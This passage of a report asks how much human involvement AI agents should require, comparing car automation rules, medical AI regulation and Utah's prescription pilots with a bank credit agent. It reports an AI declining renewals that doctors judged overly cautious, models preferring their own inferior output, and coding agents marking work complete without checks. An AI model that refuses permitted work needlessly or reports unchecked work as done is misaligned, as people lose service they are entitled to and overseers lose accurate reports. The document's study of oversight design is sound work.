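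How much weight such demands deserve depends on why people make them. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that Americans wanted very high levels of safety partly because they thought they drove better than average. To most of them, a car slightly safer than the average driver would seem less safe than their own driving. Most people can't be much better than average, so a regulator who adopted their threshold would make a common mistake part of the law.

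Waiting for much safer automated cars could also lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation simulated different introduction dates in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In most of their scenarios, allowing automated cars when they were only 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives over the following decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Their model assumed the cars would keep improving. A public backlash against early crashes could undo the benefit, so public opinion still matters.

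None of the UN or British rules described here takes its threshold from a survey, such as one asking how many times safer the public wants cars to be. The benchmark in the new UN rules is a "competent and careful human driver", in the words of the draft that Connected Automated Driving describes. Britain's Act requires ministers to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Before ministers publish the safety principles, the Act requires them to consult organisations that represent manufacturers and other businesses, road users and road-safety campaigners. Ordinary people therefore influence the rule through groups that can argue about the details.

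### What carries over to AI agents

A bank that has a survey level for "assess credit risk" has only one of the two parts of what J3016 calls a usage specification. It also needs an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the agent may work at that level. For example, the bank could let its agent grade loans alone only if they are under $10,000, the applicant has a regular salary, and the statements come from banks whose formats the agent can read reliably. Software would then have to detect when a case falls outside those conditions, as level 3 cars must, instead of relying on the agent to notice.

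The bank could also copy the way Regulation 171 words its requirements. The agent *shall* not send a decision without approval, which software can guarantee. It *shall aim to* flag unusual accounts, which it will sometimes miss. The approval screen *shall be designed to* show the evidence before the agent's proposed grade, which an auditor can check by looking at the screen.

UNECE assumes that the person will sometimes fail to respond and specifies what happens next. Stopping is nearly always a reasonable last resort for a car, but an agent may have no equivalent. If it stops after changing a customer's credit limit but before recording why, the next analyst might act on an unexplained number. The bank would have to define a safe stopping point for each kind of job, and perhaps have the software undo half-finished changes.

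The recall also shows that auditors who knew 98.8% of a bank's agents had the new approval rule would still not know whether analysts now catch more errors.

In other respects driving is a poor guide to office work. Driving is one task, and every trip involves the same few jobs of steering, watching and taking over, so engineers could agree on one way to divide them between human and machine. Office work has thousands of tasks with no common structure. The main harm in driving is also easy to recognise, because people notice crashes, police record many of them, and regulators can compare the totals with those for human drivers. In an office, a wrongly refused loan looks like any other refusal, and a leaked file may never be discovered. No regulator has defined a "careful and competent credit analyst", although a bank could start by testing its own analysts.

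The driver is in the car, can see the road and will probably be hurt in a crash. An analyst may be overseeing several agents from another building, and most mistakes harm somebody else. If fear of injury didn't keep drivers attentive, a bank shouldn't count on professional pride to keep its analysts attentive.

The one large difference in the bank's favour is that most agents can wait. A car at 130 km/h can't pause while its driver catches up, which is why so much of the regulation concerns seconds. Software can safely hold a credit decision for an hour while an analyst reads the accounts, so the bank can require a person to understand a case before the agent acts. No carmaker can ask that of somebody taking over on a motorway.

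## What do the autonomy levels of medical devices show?

Medicine resembles office work more than driving does, because it consists of thousands of different tasks. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) nevertheless borrowed the idea of levels from driving. They noted that cars had defined levels of automation and medical robots had none, and proposed six levels as "one possible framework".

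| Level | What the robot does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | Follows commands | Controls every movement |
| 1: Robot assistance | Guides or supports the movement | Stays in continuous control |
| 2: Task autonomy | Performs one task, such as a row of stitches | Chooses where the stitches go, watches and intervenes if necessary |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | Works out possible strategies and carries one out | Selects or approves the strategy |
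| 4: High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee |
| 5: Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

Level 3 resembles a permission rule that requires an agent to send its plan to a person before starting work. But Yang and colleagues warned that a level 3 robot that helps someone at home and a level 3 surgical robot can pose very different technical and regulatory problems.

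They also foresaw a legal problem at the top of the scale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and a level 5 robot would be a device that practices medicine. They suggested that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot as it licenses surgeons.

### What the FDA cleared

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identifies 49 surgical robots from a search of FDA databases for clearances between 2015 and 2023. Its autonomy scale has no level 0, so level 1 includes robots that only copy the surgeon's hand movements.

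| Level | Robots | Robots with clinical test data | Robots cleared as a new type of device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The FDA put all 49 robots in Class II, its moderate-risk category. Forty-four, including all three at level 3, went through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA first compares the devices' intended uses, then considers whether any new technology raises different questions about safety. The other five had no equivalent on the market, so they went through De Novo, the process for new types of device. Four of those five were at level 1, so whether the FDA treated a robot as new had little to do with its autonomy.

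Six of the seven robots at levels 2 and 3 had clinical data, compared with 13 of the 42 at level 1. Perhaps FDA reviewers want more evidence when a robot acts by itself. But seven robots is a small sample, and the difference could also come from what the robots do, since some of the seven cut bone or remove prostate tissue.

Robots at the same autonomy level can pose different risks. One level 3 robot mills bone for hip and knee replacements, where a mistake could disable the patient, while another harvests hair follicles for transplants. Lee and colleagues want regulators to consider autonomy levels, but they concede that risk depends on the procedure.

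They also worry about "predicate creep". Each new robot only has to resemble an earlier one, so a series of small changes can lead to a much more complex machine that has never had a full review. A bank could make the same mistake with an agent by approving each new tool because it is only slightly more powerful than the last.

Researchers disagree even about the levels of existing robots. Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robot at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, puts such robots at level 4, along with laser eye surgery. In both accounts, the surgeon approves a plan and the robot carries it out under supervision. Level 3 seems to fit Yang and colleagues' definitions better, because the surgeon has made the medical decision. A regulator who attached legal duties to the levels would have to settle such disagreements for every device.

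### Four questions instead of one level

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, took a different approach in its 2017 technical report 60601-4-1. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the report describes a device's degree of autonomy through four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. For the bone-milling robot, the software generates a plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it, and the surgeon monitors the cutting.

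The technical report is guidance, so it imposes no requirements. It asks manufacturers to determine their device's degree of autonomy and consider it in two processes they already have to carry out: risk management, in which they identify what could go wrong and reduce the danger, and usability engineering, in which they study how people will use the device and what mistakes they might make. For example, a manufacturer whose robot executes a plan by itself would have to consider whether the surgeon can notice a wrong cut in time to stop it. The report sets no maximum degree of autonomy, and manufacturers have to do this work whatever the degree.

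Lee and colleagues criticise the report for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting how surgeons and robots interact. Still, the four functions would suit a survey better than a single level would. Credit analysts could say separately who should propose a risk grade, choose it, enter it and watch for errors. An engineer could turn at least the answers about choosing and entering the grade into permission rules.

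### A diagnosis without a doctor

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

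Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues reported the trial's results in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-based Diagnostic System* (2018). Before the trial, the researchers set the accuracy that the system had to reach. They recruited 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the system's results with those of an expert reading centre that used better images.

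| | Threshold | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients it detected (sensitivity) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Healthy patients it cleared (specificity) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

"Healthy" here includes patients with only mild disease. The system passed, although the interval for sensitivity extends below the threshold, so the true value could be slightly under 85%.

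The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. It isn't for pregnant patients, because the disease can progress very quickly in pregnancy. These limits work like a car's operational design domain. The FDA also put IDx-DR in Class II, even though it reaches its result alone, which is further evidence that the FDA's risk classes don't reflect how autonomous a device is.

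Eye specialists defined the disease and read the comparison images, and the trial then tested whether the system could do without them at that step. Nobody had to ask the specialists how much they wanted to be involved. A bank could test an agent the same way on a narrow part of credit assessment, provided it had a trustworthy answer to compare with the agent's.

### Paying for human work

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that American doctors use to bill for their services. In 2022 it added a guide to describing AI in those codes, with three categories:

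| Category | What the software does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data, such as a possible lump | Interprets the data and writes a report |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures the data | Interprets the result and writes a report |
| Autonomous | Interprets the data and reaches a conclusion | Nothing at the time |

The autonomous category has three levels. At the first, the software offers a conclusion, which takes effect only if a doctor acts on it. At the second, it starts to act but gives a doctor a chance to override it. At the third, it acts unless a doctor steps in to contest it. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale for underwater robots made almost the same distinctions.

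These categories describe services and don't determine which software is safe. They affect billing, because a clinic has to choose the code that matches the work. Eye screening has one code for images that a doctor interprets remotely and another, 92229, for autonomous analysis. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays nothing for a doctor's work under 92229. A clinic that billed for a doctor's interpretation when only software had analysed the image would be making a false claim.

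Most members of the AMA panel that writes the codes are physicians. A separate AMA committee surveys doctors about how much time and effort each service takes, then recommends values that Medicare often adopts. This is perhaps the closest medicine comes to turning task-by-task surveys of practitioners into a binding rule, though the rule covers payment, not whether a doctor must take part.

It also shows a risk of using surveys whose answers affect the people giving them. Doctors who report that a service takes longer may be paid more for it. In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the surveys for low response rates and few respondents, and noted that participants could have conflicts of interest.

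### Advice that a clinician can check

Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, medical software that only gives advice is not regulated as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or similar signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

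The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the last one by stating whom the software is for, which data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in testing. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and note any that are missing. Software doesn't qualify if a decision is so urgent that the professional has no time to review the basis for the recommendation. The revision also relaxed a restriction on software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

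This condition is much more precise than "meaningful human involvement", and an inspector can check most of it by looking at the screen and the documentation. The bank could hold its approval prompts to the same standard.

But the condition is about whether a clinician *can* review the advice, so the software doesn't become a device when a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. Green's objection to human oversight policies applies here too, since the software is regulated less merely because a person is there who could check it. Congress and the FDA set the condition. Clinicians could comment on the drafts, but the condition doesn't depend on how much involvement they say they want.

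### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial there tested whether AI could select the scans that needed both. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

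Kristina Lång and colleagues had reported in 2023 that the arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%. The most important test of its safety was how many women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, because some of those cancers are ones the radiologists missed. The researchers decided in advance to count the AI arrangement as no worse if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than without AI.

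Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of cancers between screenings was 12% lower with AI, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it didn't show that AI reduces these cancers.

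MASAI is the best example here of what a requirement for human involvement could look like. The amount of involvement varied from case to case, software could apply the rule automatically, and the researchers tested it on an outcome that matters to patients. A single rating for "read mammograms" would not have captured any of this. Radiologists may well have had views about how many of them should read a scan, but the trial could test the rule without settling those views.

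We can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. Every scan still had at least one radiologist, so the trial provides no evidence for removing the last one. It also took years and about 106,000 participants. A bank could similarly assign loans at random to one analyst or two, but it would need a great many loans and would have to wait to see which went bad.

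### Utah's prescription renewals

The medical system most like an office agent is a chatbot from Doctronic, an American company, that renews prescriptions in Utah. It asks a patient for proof of identity and a photograph of the old label, then checks a national database of prescriptions. It then asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, and either sends a renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It is allowed to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances, but not to change a dose or start a new treatment.

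State law would normally forbid this. Utah has an office that can suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out when a doctor must be involved:

| Phase | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
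|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives a renewal |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state's promise not to enforce its licensing rules holds only while Doctronic keeps to the terms, so the company would lose that protection if it skipped the reviews. Patients keep their right to sue. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

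Published accounts of the terms differ. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which could mean many more reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which only 10% of cases are checked, which would mean far fewer. The contract lets the office's director amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed. Even so, a patient asking whether a doctor would review their renewal could get three different answers.

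The pilot has moved slowly. Fierce Healthcare reported seven months after the pilot began that it was still in phase 1, with doctors reviewing every case. The contract was due to expire in October 2026 unless the state granted the one extension it allows. That month, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among four such pilots. Another of the four goes further, allowing Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne with three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

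### Agreement as a pass mark

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. Agreement was lower for prescription renewals, which are a different task. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations. Doctors thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

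Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but doesn't set a minimum, so there is no pass mark to judge its results against. Utah's next agreement was with Legion, a company that renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic would have missed the first target on either measure, though the two companies handle different drugs and may count agreement differently.

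Legion's target is easy to audit because it allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, but a system with four disagreements could plausibly have a true agreement rate as low as 96%. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about one in a hundred.

A worse problem with using agreement as a pass mark is that careless reviewers would move the system to the next phase faster than careful ones, because a doctor who clicks "approve" without reading agrees with the AI every time. Doctronic's reviewers evidently objected to some recommendations, but they work for the company, and the state has begun an independent review. Planting a few unsafe renewals among the real cases, before any reach a pharmacy, would show whether the reviewers catch them.

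### What the doctors' objections changed

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because doses, side effects and the other drugs a patient takes change.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were already reviewing every renewal, that other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They offered to share the pilot's data with the board and later set up a joint working group.

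More specific objections had more effect. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about particular drugs, and in May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed new rules in response:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Three drugs that prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding before each renewal and send any "yes" to a doctor; require a doctor's visit at about 90 days and reviews twice a year |
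| Prednisone, for long-term use | Require a doctor's visit at 60 days, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

Each of these proposals specifies when a doctor must take part and why, and software could enforce most of them. "Suspend the programme" was just as clear, but the board had no power to impose it, and officials could not adopt any part of it while keeping the pilot. Clinicians seem to have had the most influence when they identified a particular danger and the point at which a person could prevent it.

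The office was less persuaded by the board's general standard. It noted in its memorandum that covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense emergency refills of some drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. It also acknowledged that good national data on how closely doctors review renewals are scarce, that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness. So the comparison with existing practice doesn't prove that the AI is safe enough. But if researchers had asked Utah's doctors how much human involvement a renewal needs, many, including some who approve renewals from a queue, would probably have described the careful reassessment in the board's letter.

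## What else could set the requirement, and how should it change over time?

Utah based its proposed drug-by-drug rules on what a wrong renewal could do to a patient, rather than on a rating of how much human involvement renewals need. A bank could also start from the consequences of an error, measure how well its agent performs, or work out where the analyst and the agent depend on each other. The bank could use these methods to answer questions that surveys answer badly, but all of them miss things that only the analysts know.

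### What a mistake would do

Singapore's framework for AI agents lists four triggers for human approval, of which only the last depends on what users want: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and boundaries that users set. OpenAI took a similar approach with Operator, a browser agent it released in 2025. Operator asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, made them watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

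Each action has its own consequences, so a rule based on consequences doesn't have to be translated from tasks to tool calls. But deciding whether an action is reversible takes some thought. A credit agent can quickly change a risk grade back, but only until the bank quotes an interest rate based on it. The bank can reverse a wrongful refusal only if somebody discovers it. For each action, the bank has to know how long it has to notice a mistake and whether anyone would notice it.

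A rough formula gives the value of one approval:

value = chance the action is wrong × loss it would cause × share of errors the reviewer catches

Suppose one risk grade in 200 is wrong and a wrong grade costs $8,000. The expected loss is $40 per grade. A reviewer who catches half of the errors saves $20 per grade, well above the $3 cost of three minutes of an analyst's time. If the reviewer catches only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did after fifty prompts, the review saves $2, which is less than it costs. The bank should then improve the review or find another safeguard, because the $40 expected loss remains.

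The bank's accounts would leave out most of the harm to an applicant it wrongly refuses, so someone has to add that harm to the loss. The formula also needs the agent's error rate, which has to come from testing.

### How well the agent performs

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define an agent's autonomy by the most complex task it can handle reliably. Their software groups an agent's clicks and keystrokes into meaningful steps, such as "adjust title fonts and sizes", and counts the smallest of these steps to get the task's complexity. They then calculate the success rate SR at each level of complexity k and choose a threshold H:

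autonomy = the highest k for which SR(k) ≥ H

If the bank's agent completed 96% of one-step tasks, 91% of three-step tasks, 83% of five-step tasks and 64% of eight-step tasks, its autonomy would be 5 with a threshold of 80% but 1 with a threshold of 95%. The choice of threshold therefore strongly affects the result, and someone has to make that choice because the measurements don't determine it.

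In their example, a user wants an agent to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm with at least an 80% chance of success. The agent's record on tasks of that complexity is too poor, so the system recommends splitting the job into simpler parts. This is useful to deployers, who might otherwise assume that more approval prompts are the only remedy for an unreliable agent.

The formula takes the highest level that the agent passes, even if the agent fails at a lower one. A bank should fix this flaw before using the formula, because Wang and colleagues found that agents had particular trouble with simpler tasks that involved finding information or coordinating with people. A safer rule would require the agent to pass at every level up to k, with enough tests at each level.

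Complexity here means the number of steps. It leaves out how much the steps depend on one another, how much conditions change during the task, and how much harm a failure would do, which could be large even for a one-step task such as transferring a million dollars.

Evidence about office work is also limited. Wang and colleagues found that the tasks in 43 benchmarks clustered in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. They classified 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, but only 1.4% of the examples came from management and 0.3% from law. Anyone deploying agents in either field will probably have to run their own tests.

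The research group Epoch AI has done this with its own staff's work. In an October round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI capability. A deployer that set permissions by the index would have given both models about the same permissions.

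Some steps of Epoch's work may not need a person, despite its result. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and one bad step can make a model fail a whole task. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let an agent decide whether its own work needs checking. A bank should copy the method rather than rely on the scores, because eleven tasks at a research group are weak evidence about lending.

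### Where person and machine need each other

A performance test can show that an agent fails without showing what a person should do about it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) address this problem in *Coactive Design* with an interdependence table they developed for teams of people and robots.

The designer splits a task into small steps and lists what each step requires, such as knowledge or the ability to see something. For each possible division of the work, one column shows how well the main performer can do the step, coloured from green (can do it) through yellow (not fully reliable) and orange (some ability, but not enough) to red (no ability). Another column shows what a partner could add, where red means the partner can't help, orange means the step needs the partner's help, yellow means the partner makes it more reliable, and green means the partner makes it more efficient.

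The designer uses the colours to work out what each participant must be able to see, predict and change. In one example, a robot can avoid obstacles but can't always tell whether an obstacle is passable. For a person to help, they have to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask before it proceeds, and the person's answer has to change where the robot goes.

Part of such a table for the credit agent, with made-up assessments, might look like this:

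| Step | Agent alone | What the analyst adds | What the design must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate ratios | Can do it | Nothing | No involvement |
| Read scanned accounts | Not fully reliable | Reliability | The agent flags unclear figures, and the analyst can see the scan and correct them |
| Judge whether profits are plausible for this trade | Some ability, but not enough | Essential knowledge | The analyst writes a view before the agent drafts the memo |

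This is far more informative than "considerable collaboration". Unlike permission rules, it can also describe an equal partnership, because the agent could just as well be the one that catches the analyst's mistakes.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it, but the robot couldn't tell whether it had grasped the hose, and the script gave the operator no chance to check. After many failures, the team let the operator preview each action and change, repeat or skip it.

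In five competition runs, the operator used about ten scripts per run, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. Eight of the fifty failed, and the operator recovered from every failure. The team scored 52 points to the runner-up's 39, although skill and good engineering may explain much of that lead. The hose script is better evidence because the table shows that the robot had no way to verify its own grasp, so the script points to what goes wrong when a script does not let the operator intervene.

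The method takes work, and two designers could reasonably colour the same cell differently. A bank could use it for the few steps where a mistake would be serious, but could hardly do so for every task in O\*NET.

### What only the people doing the work know

Somebody has to tell the designer what each step requires, and a manual usually covers only part of this. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* that a coding assistant has the open files and the user's request, but not the conventions and past decisions that a developer absorbs over months. An agent new to a bank lacks the same kind of background knowledge, and so does the consultant who writes its rules.

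A letter requesting a missing payslip could reveal where the applicant now works to a former partner, whose address is sometimes the one on file. An experienced analyst may know this, even though the request looks harmless. A benchmark would include this hazard only if someone had already reported it.

Some checks are equally hard to see from outside. An analyst typing in a builder's accounts might notice that December's profits look healthy only because the builder pays its suppliers in January. The procedure lists the typing but not this check, so if the agent takes over the typing, the check disappears, as the operator's check of the hose did.

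Workers also know who gets the blame. Díaz and colleagues describe accountability as ambiguous when a developer signs off code that an AI system wrote. The head of lending may be responsible for a bad grade according to the bank's organisation chart, but everyone in the office knows that the analyst whose name is on the file will have to explain it.

A rating from 1 to 5 captures almost none of this knowledge. Better questions would be "What do you check that isn't in the procedure?", "What nearly went wrong last year?" and "Who gets called when something goes wrong?"

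### A minimum that the survey can raise

A bank could combine these sources by setting a legal minimum, a risk minimum and a performance minimum for each action, and requiring the highest of the three. The survey could raise the result but not lower it:

required level = max(law, risk, performance, survey)

Taking a maximum makes sense only if each level includes everything in the levels below it. At level 0 the agent acts alone, and at level 1 a person checks a sample afterwards. Level 2 adds approval before the action. At level 3, the person must also record a judgement before seeing the agent's. With invented values, the rule might work out as follows:

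| Action | Law | Risk | Performance | Survey | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a missing payslip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Grade a car loan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grade a factory loan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Send a refusal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The analysts would happily leave car loans to the agent, but the bank still checks a sample. They are tired of signing refusals, but the law in this example requires a person's approval. A low rating may only mean that the work is dull. In Ghia and colleagues' survey, the tasks that workers found pointless included processing loan applications. A high rating, however, may reflect a hazard that the other three sources missed. This is the main argument for letting the survey raise the level but not lower it.

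Setting the requirement at the higher of the survey level and the minimum could entrench needless human work. Analysts who fear for their jobs could vote for approval of every payslip request, and nobody could outvote them. Random error in the survey makes the problem worse, because the rule keeps every increase above the minimum but discards decreases below it. The extra approvals then tire the reviewers the bank needs for factory loans.

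One precedent is the case of firemen on American railways, who had shovelled coal on steam engines. A 1937 agreement kept them on many diesel locomotives, which burn no coal. Their union argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to arbitration, and the arbitrators let the railways phase out most of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard work.

The best reply is to tie any raised level to a reason the bank can test and give the level an expiry date. If analysts want to approve payslip requests because of former partners' addresses, the bank can require approval at once and look for a narrower fix, such as asking a person only when the address has changed recently. If no one can name a hazard after six months and reviewers have found nothing, the level returns to 0. Analysts who want to keep a task only because they enjoy it may still deserve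 to, but the bank should negotiate that openly as a working condition, because calling it a safety rule would mislead whoever reviews it later.

The ban on lowering the risk minimum should apply to analysts' ratings, but not to evidence they report. If analysts report that they have approved 4,000 payslip requests without rejecting one, the bank has a reason to reassess the minimum. Even so, the rule leans towards caution, because lawyers and risk managers can inflate their minimums too. It would be a poor rule for actions where most of the harm comes from delay, such as freezing a stolen card.

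### Which inputs go out of date

Between January and May 2025, WORKBank's experts rated what AI could do, and models have improved a lot since then. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that AI failed every task when one of Epoch's researchers tried to automate his own job in February. By October, the leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's expanded set of tasks. A deployer that still relied on the 2025 ratings would be setting limits based on what AI could do in models that hardly anyone uses any more.

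The other inputs go out of date at different speeds. The performance minimum can change with every new model. The risk minimum changes when the scope of an action changes, for instance when the bank raises the largest loan the agent may grade. Analysts' knowledge of hazards lasts longer, but it fades once they stop doing the work.

People's wishes can move in the opposite direction from the technology. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 Swiss residents in early 2022 and another 1,488 in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Both groups considered the same seven decisions, including granting a loan, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner, and chose the best way to make each one:

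| Preferred arrangement | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, a person checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The share of "not acceptable at all" answers about AI decisions also rose, from 23.9% to 30.1%. For loans, the average desired level of human control rose from 2.55 to 2.81 on a four-point scale.

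Baumann and colleagues gave both groups the same definition of AI and weighted the answers to match the Swiss population, so differences in wording or recruitment probably don't explain the change. But they interviewed different people each time and can't show that ChatGPT caused it. The respondents were members of the public judging decisions about people, not workers judging their own tasks, and opinions may have changed again since 2023.

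Still, the survey gives reason to doubt that people will ask for less control as AI improves. A bank that repeats its own survey may find that the agent needs less human involvement to perform well, while analysts want more, and it then has to find out why. If analysts have seen the agent fail in new ways, the bank's performance tests are missing something. If they have read alarming news about other systems, an explanation may be more appropriate than a new approval step.

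### Autonomy that an agent earns and can lose

Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. If an agent proves reliable, the deployer can relax the approvals, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Under the principle, developers should base autonomy on records of the agent's performance instead of fixing it in advance. The principle explains how to relax approvals, but it sets no thresholds and does not explain when to restore them.

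Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, fill in more of the details for agents that map disasters from satellite images. They adapt Feng and colleagues' five user roles into a ladder, which an agent climbs one rung at a time by passing tests:

1. It answers benchmark questions, including some that the data can't answer.
2. It replays past emergencies, and evaluators compare its maps with those that analysts delivered.
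3. It works on live emergencies in the background, but nobody releases its maps.
4. Its maps go through the normal quality checks.
5. It handles low-consequence parts of the work alone, and loses that permission if its performance drifts.

An agent that fails moves back to a lower stage. For the first stage, Angelidis and colleagues want to measure how often an agent gets the same task right several times in a row. If errors are independent, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets five runs in a row right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). They also want agents to decline impossible requests. In one benchmark they re-examined, the model that did best on solvable tasks rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while another model rejected 90%. They conclude that no mapping agent has formally passed even the first stage.

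A bank could replay old loan files in the same way, at no risk to applicants. But the bank knows how a loan turned out only if it granted the loan, so replay won't reveal which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) propose levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. They examined 45 working sessions and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. Agents marked 322 items as complete after making edits, but only 42% of these had a check between the edit and the claim. The proposed target for letting agents build on one another's work is 95%. All the sessions came from one developer, and a check counted even if the code failed it, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

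Under their scheme, an agent loses a level automatically when a measure passes its limit, for example because a model upgrade has made unchecked work more common. This is an important trigger, because an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight while its name and permissions stay the same. A bank's full list might be:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, new tool or higher loan limit | Restore approvals until the agent passes the replay tests again |
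| Too many errors in a checked sample | Restore approvals for that action immediately |
| One serious harm | Stop the action and investigate |
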